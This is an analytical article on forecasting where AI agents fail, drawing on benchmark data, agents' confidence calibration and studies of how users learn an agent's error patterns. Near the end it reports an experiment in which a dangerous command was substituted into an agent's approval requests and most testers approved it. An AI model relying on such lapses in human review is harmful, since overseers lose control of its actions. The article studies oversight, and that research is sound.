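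A second score for forecasts is how often a randomly chosen pass had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. This is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A forecaster with no information about individual tasks scores 50 percent. The table gives both scores for agents that succeed half the time, using the best possible forecast in each case.

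| Agent | What the forecaster knows | Brier score | Pass has the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Every p_i | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.1 on the rest | Every p_i | 0.09 | 90% |
| The same agent | Only the length of the request | 0.19 | 74% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Every p_i | 0.17 | 83% |
| Coin-flip | Every p_i | 0.25 | 50% |

Knowing everything about the tasks doesn't help predict which ones the coin-flip agent will fail, though its total score is easy to predict. The best forecast is a 50 percent chance of success on every task, and any attempt to tell tasks apart makes the expected Brier score worse. For example, forecasting 70 percent for half of the tasks and 30 percent for the others would raise the expected score from 0.25 to 0.29. Such forecasts may do better by luck on one set of 20 tasks, but they won't do so reliably on others.

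### Tasks of the same kind

Outside of testing, people rarely give an agent the identical task twice. An office worker who has an agent record an equipment fault today will want it to record a different fault tomorrow. So it matters how well an agent's success on some tasks predicts its success on others of the same kind.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested this on software from their employer, ServiceNow, which companies use to manage requests to their IT departments. Their agent typed commands that call the software's programming interface. The test had 33 types of task, such as ordering a laptop from a catalog, sorting a list or creating a fault record. Each type had ten instances, with the same operation but different records and values. Their pass^10 is therefore the chance that an agent handles all ten instances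 of a type, not the chance that it completes one task in all ten attempts.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7 percent of the time, but it succeeded on all ten instances of only 40.6 percent of task types. The table compares it with three other models. The last column shows how much of the variation in outcomes task type explains, calculated from the reported chances that all of three instances succeed and that at least one does.

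| Model | Success rate | Types passed ten out of ten | The same, if type made no difference | Types failed ten out of ten | Variation explained by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 7% | 15.2% | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 9% | 3.1% | about 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% | 9% | 3.0% | about 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% | 4% | 3.0% | about 13% |

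The four success rates are within six points of one another, yet the type of task is about five times as informative about whether GPT-5.4 will succeed as about whether Sonnet 4.6 will. Someone who had watched GPT-5.4 for a while could say which types to give it, because it always succeeded on nearly half of them and always failed on a seventh. Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results on about 88 percent of the types, so its user would know only that most requests work.

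Bechard and colleagues ran each instance once in the main comparison, so the variation that type doesn't explain could come from hidden differences between instances or from chance. They repeated the ServiceNow test three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all the unexplained variation were chance, the total score would vary by about 1.9 percentage points between repeats. The observed standard deviations, for this agent and two that used other interfaces, were between 0.5 and 1.4 points. This suggests some hidden differences between instances, although three repeats are too few to be sure.

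Success depended heavily on the kind of operation. Across the four models, the agent completed all ten instances for 69.4 percent of the catalog-ordering types and 55.0 percent of the form-filling types. It never completed all ten for any type in the categories that involved reading or computing a value shown on screen. For a figure in a dashboard chart, it had to recompute the number from the underlying records, and the chart might round or format it differently. Its average success rate on dashboard tasks was 39.1 percent, so a user who knows the category can expect failures without knowing which charts will cause them.

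ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the agent failed at this type of task on every instance with every model. It sent what looked like the right request and got a response indicating success, but the switch never took effect because it depends on cookies held by a web browser. An agent that used a browser needed two clicks and succeeded 95 percent of the time. Nothing in the wording of the request suggests that it is harder than ordering a laptop, but after a few failures a user could predict the rest from the name of the operation alone.

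On the same 330 tasks, with Sonnet 4.6, the command-line agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the command-line agent failed. Always picking the right agent would have given a success rate of 89.1 percent, compared with about 73 percent for either alone. When Bechard and colleagues gave a single agent both tools and let it choose, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 percent, no better than with one tool. Opus 4.6 reached 83.0 percent, about four points above its better single-tool result.

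A figure like 89.1 percent overstates what better foresight could achieve, because it assumes the chooser already knows how each single run turned out. If two agents each had an independent 50 percent chance of success on every task and attempted each task once, a chooser with hindsight would score 75 percent on average, but no one choosing in advance could average more than 50. Without repeated runs by both agents, we cannot tell how much of the 16-point gap a good chooser could close.

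### The time a person would need

The time a human needs for a task is the best-known predictor of an agent's success, because METR's time horizons are based on it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined how well it works on nine existing benchmarks. The paper measures the strength of the relation as the factor by which the odds of failure rise when the human time doubles. On METR's own suite of software and research tasks, the factor averages about 1.8. METR considers the relation too weak to define a horizon if the factor is below 1.28 for more than half of the models tested.

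Suppose an agent has an even chance of success on tasks that take a human one hour. If its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the human time doubles, it has about a 14 percent chance on eight-hour tasks, so knowing the human time helps a lot in predicting which tasks it will fail. If the factor is 1.28, it still has a 32 percent chance on eight-hour tasks, and knowing the human time helps less.

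The relation was strong on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and weak on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length is a poor measure of human time because a person can skip through a long video. METR therefore also looked at how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions and found a very weak relation, or none, between that amount and success. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps, since a question usually refers to a few moments however long the video is.

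The price a client pays for a job is also a poor predictor of an agent's success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, the success of OpenAI's o1 model showed no significant relation to a job's price range. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in benchmarks where the time a task takes a human does predict success.

A predictor of failure can also stop working as agents improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the time humans needed seemed to predict the failures of the older GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data are noisy, but METR saw the same weakening on the video questions as models came close to the top score. A strong model's few remaining failures may have causes unrelated to how long a question takes, such as an unusual fact or a faulty answer key.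 These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the measured slopes are weak evidence about current agents.

Even where human time predicts success well overall, it may be nearly useless for the tasks a user is unsure about. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and task lengths are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one second to 20 hours. If METR's curve with β = 1 is right, human time explains about half of the variation in outcomes, but most of that comes from distinguishing ten-second tasks from ten-hour ones, which doesn't require the curve.

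GPT-5's results near its horizon are quite different. Among its tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, where the between-task share was about 0.7, the curve's predictions differ so little that human time explains only about 1 percent of the variation. Someone who knew only the human time could therefore have foreseen almost none of the repeatable variation. Other features, such as whether a task resembled common programming work, might have revealed some of it.

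### Human ratings of difficulty

Benchmark tasks often have difficulty ratings, which can help a user foresee where an agent will fail. The GAIA benchmark has three levels. Tasks at the lowest level take one or two steps, those at the middle level take three to five steps and perhaps several tools, and those at the highest level take six or more steps. In the Princeton test, all 15 models were less accurate at the higher levels, and the gap between strong and weak models was widest at the highest level.

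The difficulty levels were less useful for predicting how consistent an agent would be. Most models became steadily more or less consistent as the tasks got harder. One might have expected medium tasks to be the most variable, with the agent always passing easy ones and always failing hard ones. Some models were probably more consistent on hard tasks because they nearly always failed them.

GAIA also shows that people can misjudge which tasks are easy for AI systems. It deliberately includes tasks that are conceptually simple for people, who solve more than 90 percent of them, but difficult for AI systems. A user who asked only whether a person could do each task would have predicted that the systems would succeed on nearly all of them.

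*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) had already found a similar limit in language models that answered questions without tools. It compared people's ratings of the questions' difficulty with the models' errors. Questions that people found easier were also easier for the models, so the ratings did forecast success on average. But for larger models with more training in following instructions, no range of questions was so easy that users could count on the models to make no mistakes. Those models are several generations old, but recent models still occasionally fail trivial tasks in METR's suite.

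A single rating may be too crude, because a task can demand a lot of knowledge and very little reasoning, or the reverse. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales and used a model's record on those scales to forecast its success on new questions. They report that this gave better forecasts than methods that learn from the questions' text, especially for kinds of question the forecaster hadn't seen before. The 15 models were tested on answering questions, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which adds some randomness. Such ratings can also use only what the rater sees, so they would give the two bug reports with the accented file names the same profile on every scale.

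### The agent's own confidence

An agent might have information about its chances that a user can't see, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. After each task, the Princeton researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. The agent could see the full record of its run, and they prompted it to consider any errors, how reliable its information was and whether anything had been ambiguous. They chose this method because anyone can use it. Users of commercial models generally can't see the internal numbers that might indicate uncertainty, and using a second model as a judge takes extra time and money.

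The researchers scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate on average. To calculate it, they sorted the runs into bands by stated confidence, averaged the gap between confidence and actual success over the bands, and subtracted the result from 1. Discrimination measures whether the agent was more confident when it passed than when it failed, and its score is the AUROC from the table of best forecasts.

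*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* illustrates the difference with an agent that looks for bugs in new code. A team lets it block changes automatically whenever its confidence is above 85 percent, but later finds that it is poorly calibrated, since the warnings it gives with 90 percent confidence are right only 55 percent of the time. Someone then rescales the numbers to match the true rates on average, but the agent now gives about 70 percent to nearly every warning, real or spurious. It is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the team tell which warnings to trust. In Murphy's terms, it has little calibration error and little resolution.

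Calibration is enough for a manager who only wants to know how many of next month's 100 requests a person will need to finish, which the manager can estimate from the average. Deciding which requests to check takes discrimination. An agent with good discrimination helps with this even if its calibration is poor, because the manager can accept the half of the results that the agent is most confident about and check the rest.

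Princeton's dashboard gives calibration and discrimination scores for its 15 agents, averaged across customer service and general assistance. Calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75, and random confidence would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 80.0 percent of the time, is tied for the lowest discrimination score. In a random pair of one pass and one failure, it was more confident about the pass only slightly more than half the time.

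The dashboard also reports one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. For five of the agents, the next table compares this score with that of a forecaster that ignores the task and always states the agent's own success rate.

| Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination | One minus Brier score | The same, always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
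| 74.6% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 71.1% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 50.3% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 16.7% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Only three of the 15 agents beat the constant forecast: the two in the table and one with a success rate of 66.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, which didn't know their own success rates on these benchmarks. But a company that has kept a record of an agent's results would know its average, which for most of these agents would be a better guide than the agent's own forecast. The least accurate agent does worst because it was confident about many tasks that it failed.

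Newer models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is closer to how often they succeed. Their discrimination, or ability to tell their successes from their failures, has generally improved on the customer-service conversations of τ-bench but has stagnated or fallen on GAIA. The researchers suggest that conversations may be easier to judge because the customer's replies hint at whether the request has gone well, whereas an agent searching the web gets no such feedback.

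Almost all the agents were less overconfident on GAIA than on τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models were modestly better. Keeping only the answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy a little for most agents on GAIA, with the largest gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, choosing answers by confidence was mostly no better than choosing them at random, apart from a modest gain for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The τ-bench test used only 26 tasks, so small gains would be hard to see.

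Faulty tasks make agents look worse at judging whether their answers are correct. When the researchers removed the τ-bench tasks with errors, calibration was among the scores that improved most. An agent that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

These scores measure confidence after the run, so they don't show whether agents can foresee failure. The limit from Murphy's formula applies only to forecasts made beforehand. A coin-flip agent can't know before a run whether it will fix a bug, so its discrimination at that point can't be better than 0.5. Afterwards it can run the program and see whether it still crashes, so in principle its discrimination could be perfect. That makes the scores of 0.54 to 0.75 more disappointing, because the agents had a record of the run and still often failed to recognise that they had failed.

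A confidence estimate made before a run can keep someone from delegating a task the agent will fail, or from giving it access to something it might damage, while one made afterwards can only help them choose which finished work to check. The Princeton researchers list as an open question whether people would judge better when to trust an agent if they saw measured reliability figures instead of the agent's own statements of confidence.

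## How people learn where an agent fails

Few users know an agent's probability of success on each task. They learn from the results they get in their own work, and what they can learn from one result depends on how those probabilities are spread across tasks.

Take an agent that succeeds half the time overall and has just passed a task on the first try. The chance that it passes the same task again is 1 for the all-or-nothing agent, 2/3 for the agent whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 1/2 for the coin-flip agent. The 2/3 arises because a pass is more likely to have come from a task the agent is good at. A task with p_i = 0.8 produces a pass four times as often as a task with p_i = 0.2, so after a pass the user should give the first possibility four times the weight of the second. In general, the chance of a second pass is the chance of two passes divided by the chance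 of one. With p as the overall success rate, that works out as

chance of a pass after a pass = p + (1 − p) × between-task share

chance of a pass after a failure = p × (1 − between-task share)

The beta formula from earlier, (a + u) / (a + b + m), extends this to u passes in m runs. The table gives the chance that the next run of the same task passes, for four agents that all succeed half the time. The second agent has a share of 0.7, like GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its horizon.

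| Results so far on one task | All-or-nothing | Share of 0.7 | Evenly spread | Coin-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 100% | 85% | 67% | 50% |
| Two passes | 100% | 91% | 75% | 50% |
| Five passes | 100% | 96% | 86% | 50% |
| One pass, one failure | can't happen | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four passes, one failure | can't happen | 78% | 71% | 50% |

When the share is high, most of what a user learns comes from the first result. A user needs about five straight passes from the evenly spread agent to be as confident as they would be after one pass from the agent in the second column.

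The figures in each column apply to a user who knows which agent they have, but a single pass doesn't help the user tell, because all four agents have the same success rate. A user who thinks the all-or-nothing agent and the coin-flip agent equally likely should still think so after one pass, and should put the chance of passing the same task again at 75 percent. If the second run passes, the all-or-nothing agent becomes twice as likely as the other, and the chance of a third pass rises to 83 percent. If the second run fails, the user knows that the agent isn't all-or-nothing. But people with work to finish seldom rerun a task that has already succeeded.

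A success teaches less about other tasks. In the ServiceNow test, the type of task explained about 64 percent of the variation in GPT-5.4's results and about 13 percent in Sonnet 4.6's. By the formulas above, one success with GPT-5.4 raises the chance of success on another task of the same type from 77 to 92 percent, and one failure lowers it to 28 percent. For Sonnet 4.6, one success raises the chance from 73 to 77 percent, and one failure lowers it to 64 percent. A single result is therefore much more useful for predicting how GPT-5.4 will do on similar tasks than for predicting how Sonnet 4.6 will.

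A user may also see an impressive success only because someone picked it from several attempts. Suppose one agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a difficult task and another has a 10 percent chance. If each tries once, a success is five times as likely to come from the stronger agent. If someone runs each agent ten times and shows only the best result, the stronger agent has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success and the weaker one 65 percent, so a success is only about 1.5 times as likely to come from the stronger agent. Viewers of a demonstration rarely know how many attempts came before it.

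### Learning a pattern from experience

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well real people learn to recognize when an AI is wrong. Participants hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the participant could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. On average, accepting therefore earned more than pressing the button only when Marvin had more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

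The game decided at random which objects counted as defective, so participants couldn't get better at judging the objects themselves. They saw the outcome after every round and could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. Marvin's errors followed a rule about visible features, such as being wrong on every small circle. Bansal and colleagues call the line between Marvin's successes and errors its error boundary, and they call the participant's idea of that line a mental model.

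On average, participants learned over the rounds, narrowing the gap between their earnings and those of a player who knew the rule. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned about those separately, made another mistake on a small red one, and finally worked out that color made no difference. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds. This was an easy rule, which depended on two of the three visible features and had no exceptions.

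The researchers varied the complexity of the rule that determined when Marvin failed. Participants earned more when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Their earnings also generally fell as objects had more visible features, as we would expect, since more features allow more possible explanations for an error. If each feature has two values, there are 12 possible two-feature combinations among three features and 40 among five, and each error is consistent with several of them.

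They then made Marvin's errors partly random. In three conditions, Marvin failed on 100, 85 or 70 percent of the objects that matched the rule and never on the others. The share of participants who made the right choice rose with experience, although the extra randomness made the rule harder to learn and people slower to trust Marvin. In a fourth condition, Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that matched the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, and the share who made the right choice stayed close to 50 percent.

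Errors on both sides did so much more damage because an error no longer proved that the object belonged to the bad group, as it does when Marvin fails only on objects that match the rule. The payoffs may also explain part of the result. In the fourth condition, accepting Marvin's answer on a good object earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed on such objects. Someone who gave up and pressed the button every time therefore lost very little.

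Each condition had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to find the rule, in which case the results would make learning look easier than it was.

Marvin's first condition is the best case for a user because its failures are repeatable and tied to something visible. But Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random to a user even when they aren't, since cases that differ for the model may look identical to the person. The two bug reports about accented file names are an example. A user who gives the agent many such bugs, each of them once, sees a mixture of successes and failures that looks just like a coin-flip agent's.

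They advise developers to prefer the model with the simpler and less random errors when two models are about equally accurate, and to consider it even when it is slightly less accurate. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) similarly suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner, although this goes beyond what its experiment with a combat game tested. The researchers planted failures in the AI, so that in certain situations it would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. For example, it failed if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. People who understood the rule chose better when to switch the AI on, and could avoid the failure while using it by luring enemies out of that corner.

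Few studies have followed up directly. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error. The Marvin result also may not carry over to agents, because Marvin gave one-word advice and the game showed a moment later whether it was right. Someone who delegates an afternoon's work to an agent gets perhaps a few results a day and may have to check each one themselves.

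Knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it will fail. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes made ungrammatical suggestions. Some had first read a description of what the assistant did, and others a description of how it worked. Those who read how it worked understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

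### Generalising from one answer to other questions

Users can't try an agent on every task, so they guess where it will fail from the tasks they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these guesses. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, including school subjects, law, business and puzzles designed to be hard for language models. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

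For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change someone's mind. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person's estimate would change. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. On average, BERT predicted a 46 percent chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

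People can wrongly expect a model that succeeds at one task to succeed at a related one. In the survey, participants who saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the arithmetic wrong. Llama-2 70B also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality rests on, but misidentified which of two short stories described something clearly immoral. It correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle and failed on an almost identical one.

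Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain how such guesses can make a stronger model worse to use. Both models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model knows only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions. A user who concludes that the second model is good at mathematics will ask it all three kinds. With ten questions of each kind and Marvin's payoffs, the first model earns 40 cents. The second answers 20 questions correctly and ten wrongly, and loses 80 cents.

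The researchers then tested whether this happens with real models by comparing BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, using a score from 0 to 1. A correct answer scores the chance of success that people would have given it, and a wrong answer scores one minus that chance. Wrong answers can carry extra weight to represent a cautious user who relies on the model only when at least 90, 95 or 99 percent sure that it will answer correctly.

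| Model | Uses it when 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for the least cautious user (50 percent) and worst for the most cautious one (99 percent). Alpaca, a small model, did the opposite. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence.

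The reversal is weak evidence, because the eight scores at 99 percent all lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low level of the scores is more informative. Someone who always answered "50 percent" would score 0.5 in every column, but no model reached 0.41 at the three stricter settings. At 99 percent, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and people would have given those questions a little over a 60 percent chance of success for every model. After seeing the model's answer to one other question, they couldn't tell which questions it would fail.

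This problem is worse with a better model, probably because it gets the first question right more often, which makes people more confident about everything related to that question, including what it will get wrong. This would happen to some extent even if its errors were no stranger than a weaker model's.

The models in this study are now old, and people had only one answer to use each time they revised an estimate. Other experiments gave people more information. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8.

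Participants who received feedback adjusted quickly during the first four to six sets and slowly afterwards. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than human partners with similar scores. Kelly and colleagues also found that people expect an AI's performance to vary less across kinds of problem than a person's does. Someone with that expectation will be slow to notice that an agent fails at one kind of work.

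Research on older forms of automation had raised the same issue. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2004 review of trust in automation, in which Lee and See argue that, among other things, trust should differ between situations a system can handle and those it can't. A user can trust a system the right amount on average and still rely on it in the wrong places, just as an agent's stated confidence can match its success rate without separating its successes from its failures.

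*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people react to where a tool fails as well as how often. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The auction rules made it in their interest to bid what that chance was worth to them.

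More errors led to lower bids, on average 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. So people noticed the error rate, but their bids fell by less than a third as much. The low bids may be partly reasonable, since participants had to write their own requests and may have doubted their ability to do it well.

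Whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams made little difference to people's bids. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a gap that chance could explain. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more. Those failures did cause a larger drop in participants' ratings of how much AI would help them. An exploratory analysis also found that, after five errors, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less if the errors had been on easy tasks.

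Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends on whether its failures match what they expect and on how clearly they can see the pattern in those failures. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, yet people readily rely on it because they know exactly what it does. In their experiment, the failures were about equally easy to spot in both conditions, so they propose a further test with errors that occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect these errors to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. They mainly compared average bids, which doesn't show whether people bid less for the particular diagrams that the tool was bad at.

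### What spoils learning in practice

Participants in these experiments saw a fair sample of results with the right answers attached, whereas ordinary users choose which tasks to try based on earlier results. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, and a user stops giving it any type of work at which it has once failed. After up to three tries at each type, the user will have given up on about half of them (1 − 0.8^3 = 49 percent) and will believe that the agent is good at some kinds of work and bad at others. They will never discover the mistake, because they no longer test the types they gave up on. If people respond more strongly to errors than to successes, as BERT's predictions suggest, this mistake will be common.

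Users who overestimate an agent correct their mistake only if they encounter its failures. If an agent always fails on a particular 5 percent of a user's work, there is a 36 percent chance that the user's first 20 tasks include none of those failures. The user may then still believe that the agent can do everything.

Some failures are silent, meaning that the work looks finished, as when the ServiceNow agent seemed to have switched users. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and its user overlooks half of the failures, the user will record a success rate of 85 percent. Silent failures do more damage if they all belong to one type of task. The user counts each one as a success, grows more confident about that type and hands over more of it, so the user's judgment of the agent becomes less accurate with experience.

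A single user also sees far fewer results than the developer, who can test an agent thousands of times. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users short descriptions of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. Such a description could spare a user from learning about many serious failures by experiencing them, provided the user can recognise which cases belong to those groups.

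### Relearning after an update

What a user has learned about where an agent fails applies to one version of it. In a separate 2019 study, which *Beyond Accuracy* summarises, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the person and the AI perform worse together, if the new model makes errors where the user had learned to trust the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of that study, argues that developers should keep an updated system compatible with users' expectations.

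In the assembly-line game, participants can earn less after an update that makes Marvin more accurate. Suppose the old Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects and the participant knows exactly which ones. They accept those 80 recommendations, use the button for the rest, and earn $3.20. The new Marvin is right on 90 objects, but only 70 of them are among the old 80. A participant who keeps accepting the same 80 recommendations now gets 70 right and ten wrong, and earns $1.20. If they learned which 90 are right, they could earn $3.60.

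Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right, which is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent, in this example. For agents, chance can lower this figure even when nothing has changed. An agent with a 50 percent success rate and a between-task share of 0.7 passes a task it has passed before only 85 percent of the time, so a tester who ran the same unchanged agent twice would find a compatibility of about 85 percent and might wrongly conclude that it had been updated. Comparing an old agent with a new one therefore takes repeated runs of both. A user who sees a task that had seemed dependable fail the day after an update has the same problem, and needs a few more runs to tell whether the agent has changed or was never that dependable.

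### How reliance changes with experience

People rely on agents more as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in February 2026 with data from Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asked the user to approve each action. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same span, the share of work steps at which the user interrupted the agent rose from about 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking every step, which makes interruptions rarely necessary, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

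These curves could reflect learning, since people who know where an agent tends to fail can watch it more closely there and leave it alone elsewhere. But they could also have other causes. Anthropic notes, in the text that appears in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may simply be changing a default setting because they prefer more independence. People for whom the agent works badly are also less likely to stay for 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably contains more people who had good reason to trust it from the start.

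An approval rate doesn't show whether users approve the right sessions. Suppose two users each let 40 percent of their sessions run unsupervised, and 60 percent of each user's sessions would go well without supervision. If the first user has learned which sessions are safe and picks only those, none of the unsupervised sessions goes wrong. If the second picks at random, 40 percent of the unsupervised sessions go wrong. To tell the two users apart, a researcher would need to compare the outcomes of their unsupervised and supervised sessions, and see whether the difference grows with experience.

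Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 percent of its plans. Most individual requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

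An experiment Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code.

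In a 1993 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who supervised an automatic monitor while busy with other tasks missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Experience with a steady system teaches people, correctly, that the next result will probably be fine, but it also leads them to stop looking for failures. If they don't see the failures, they can't learn what those failures have in common.

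## Delegating, retrying and checking under each kind of failure

Users who know something about how an agent fails can give it different tasks, run it again after a failure, or check its results more carefully. Which of these helps most depends on the kind of failure and on how much work it takes to check a result.

### An example with a perfect check

Suppose a correctly finished task is worth 100, a run costs 10 and a check costs 20. The check is always accurate, and the user can leave a task undone at no cost. An unnoticed mistake would do so much harm that the user never uses a result that might be wrong.

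For both the all-or-nothing agent A and the coin-flip agent B, one checked attempt costs 30 and succeeds half the time, so it nets 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 on average.

If the user retries until the check passes, B finishes every task in two attempts on average, at a cost of 60 and a net gain of 40. Retrying A's failed tasks only adds cost, because they fail every time. A single retry after each failure lowers A's average net gain from 20 to 5, and a user who kept retrying until every task succeeded would keep paying indefinitely.

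A's user benefits from learning which half of the tasks A can do (see the previous section). If they delegate only those tasks and skip the check, they net 90 on each and nothing on the rest, for an average of 45 over all tasks.

| Way of working | Agent | Average when a check costs 20 | Average when a check costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checked attempt at every task | A or B | 20 | 0 |
| Retry until the check passes | B | 40 | 0 |
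| One retry after a failure | A | 5 | −25 |
| Known good half only, unchecked | A | 45 | 45 |

If a check costs 40, each attempt with B costs 50 including the check, which equals the average return from an even chance of earning 100. Retrying with B therefore gains nothing on average, while A's value stays at 45 because nobody pays for a check.

Write V for the value of a finished task, R for the cost of a run, C for the cost of a check and p for the success rate. The average per task is then

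one checked attempt: pV − (R + C)

retrying until success, coin-flip agent: V − (R + C)/p

known good tasks only, all-or-nothing agent: p(V − R)

The expression for retrying is the one for a single attempt divided by p. Retrying a coin-flip agent therefore increases the profit if a single checked attempt is profitable, and increases the loss if it is not. With the numbers above, B with retries earns as much as A with a well-informed user when a check costs 17.5. A user should prefer B if checks cost less than that, and A if they cost more.

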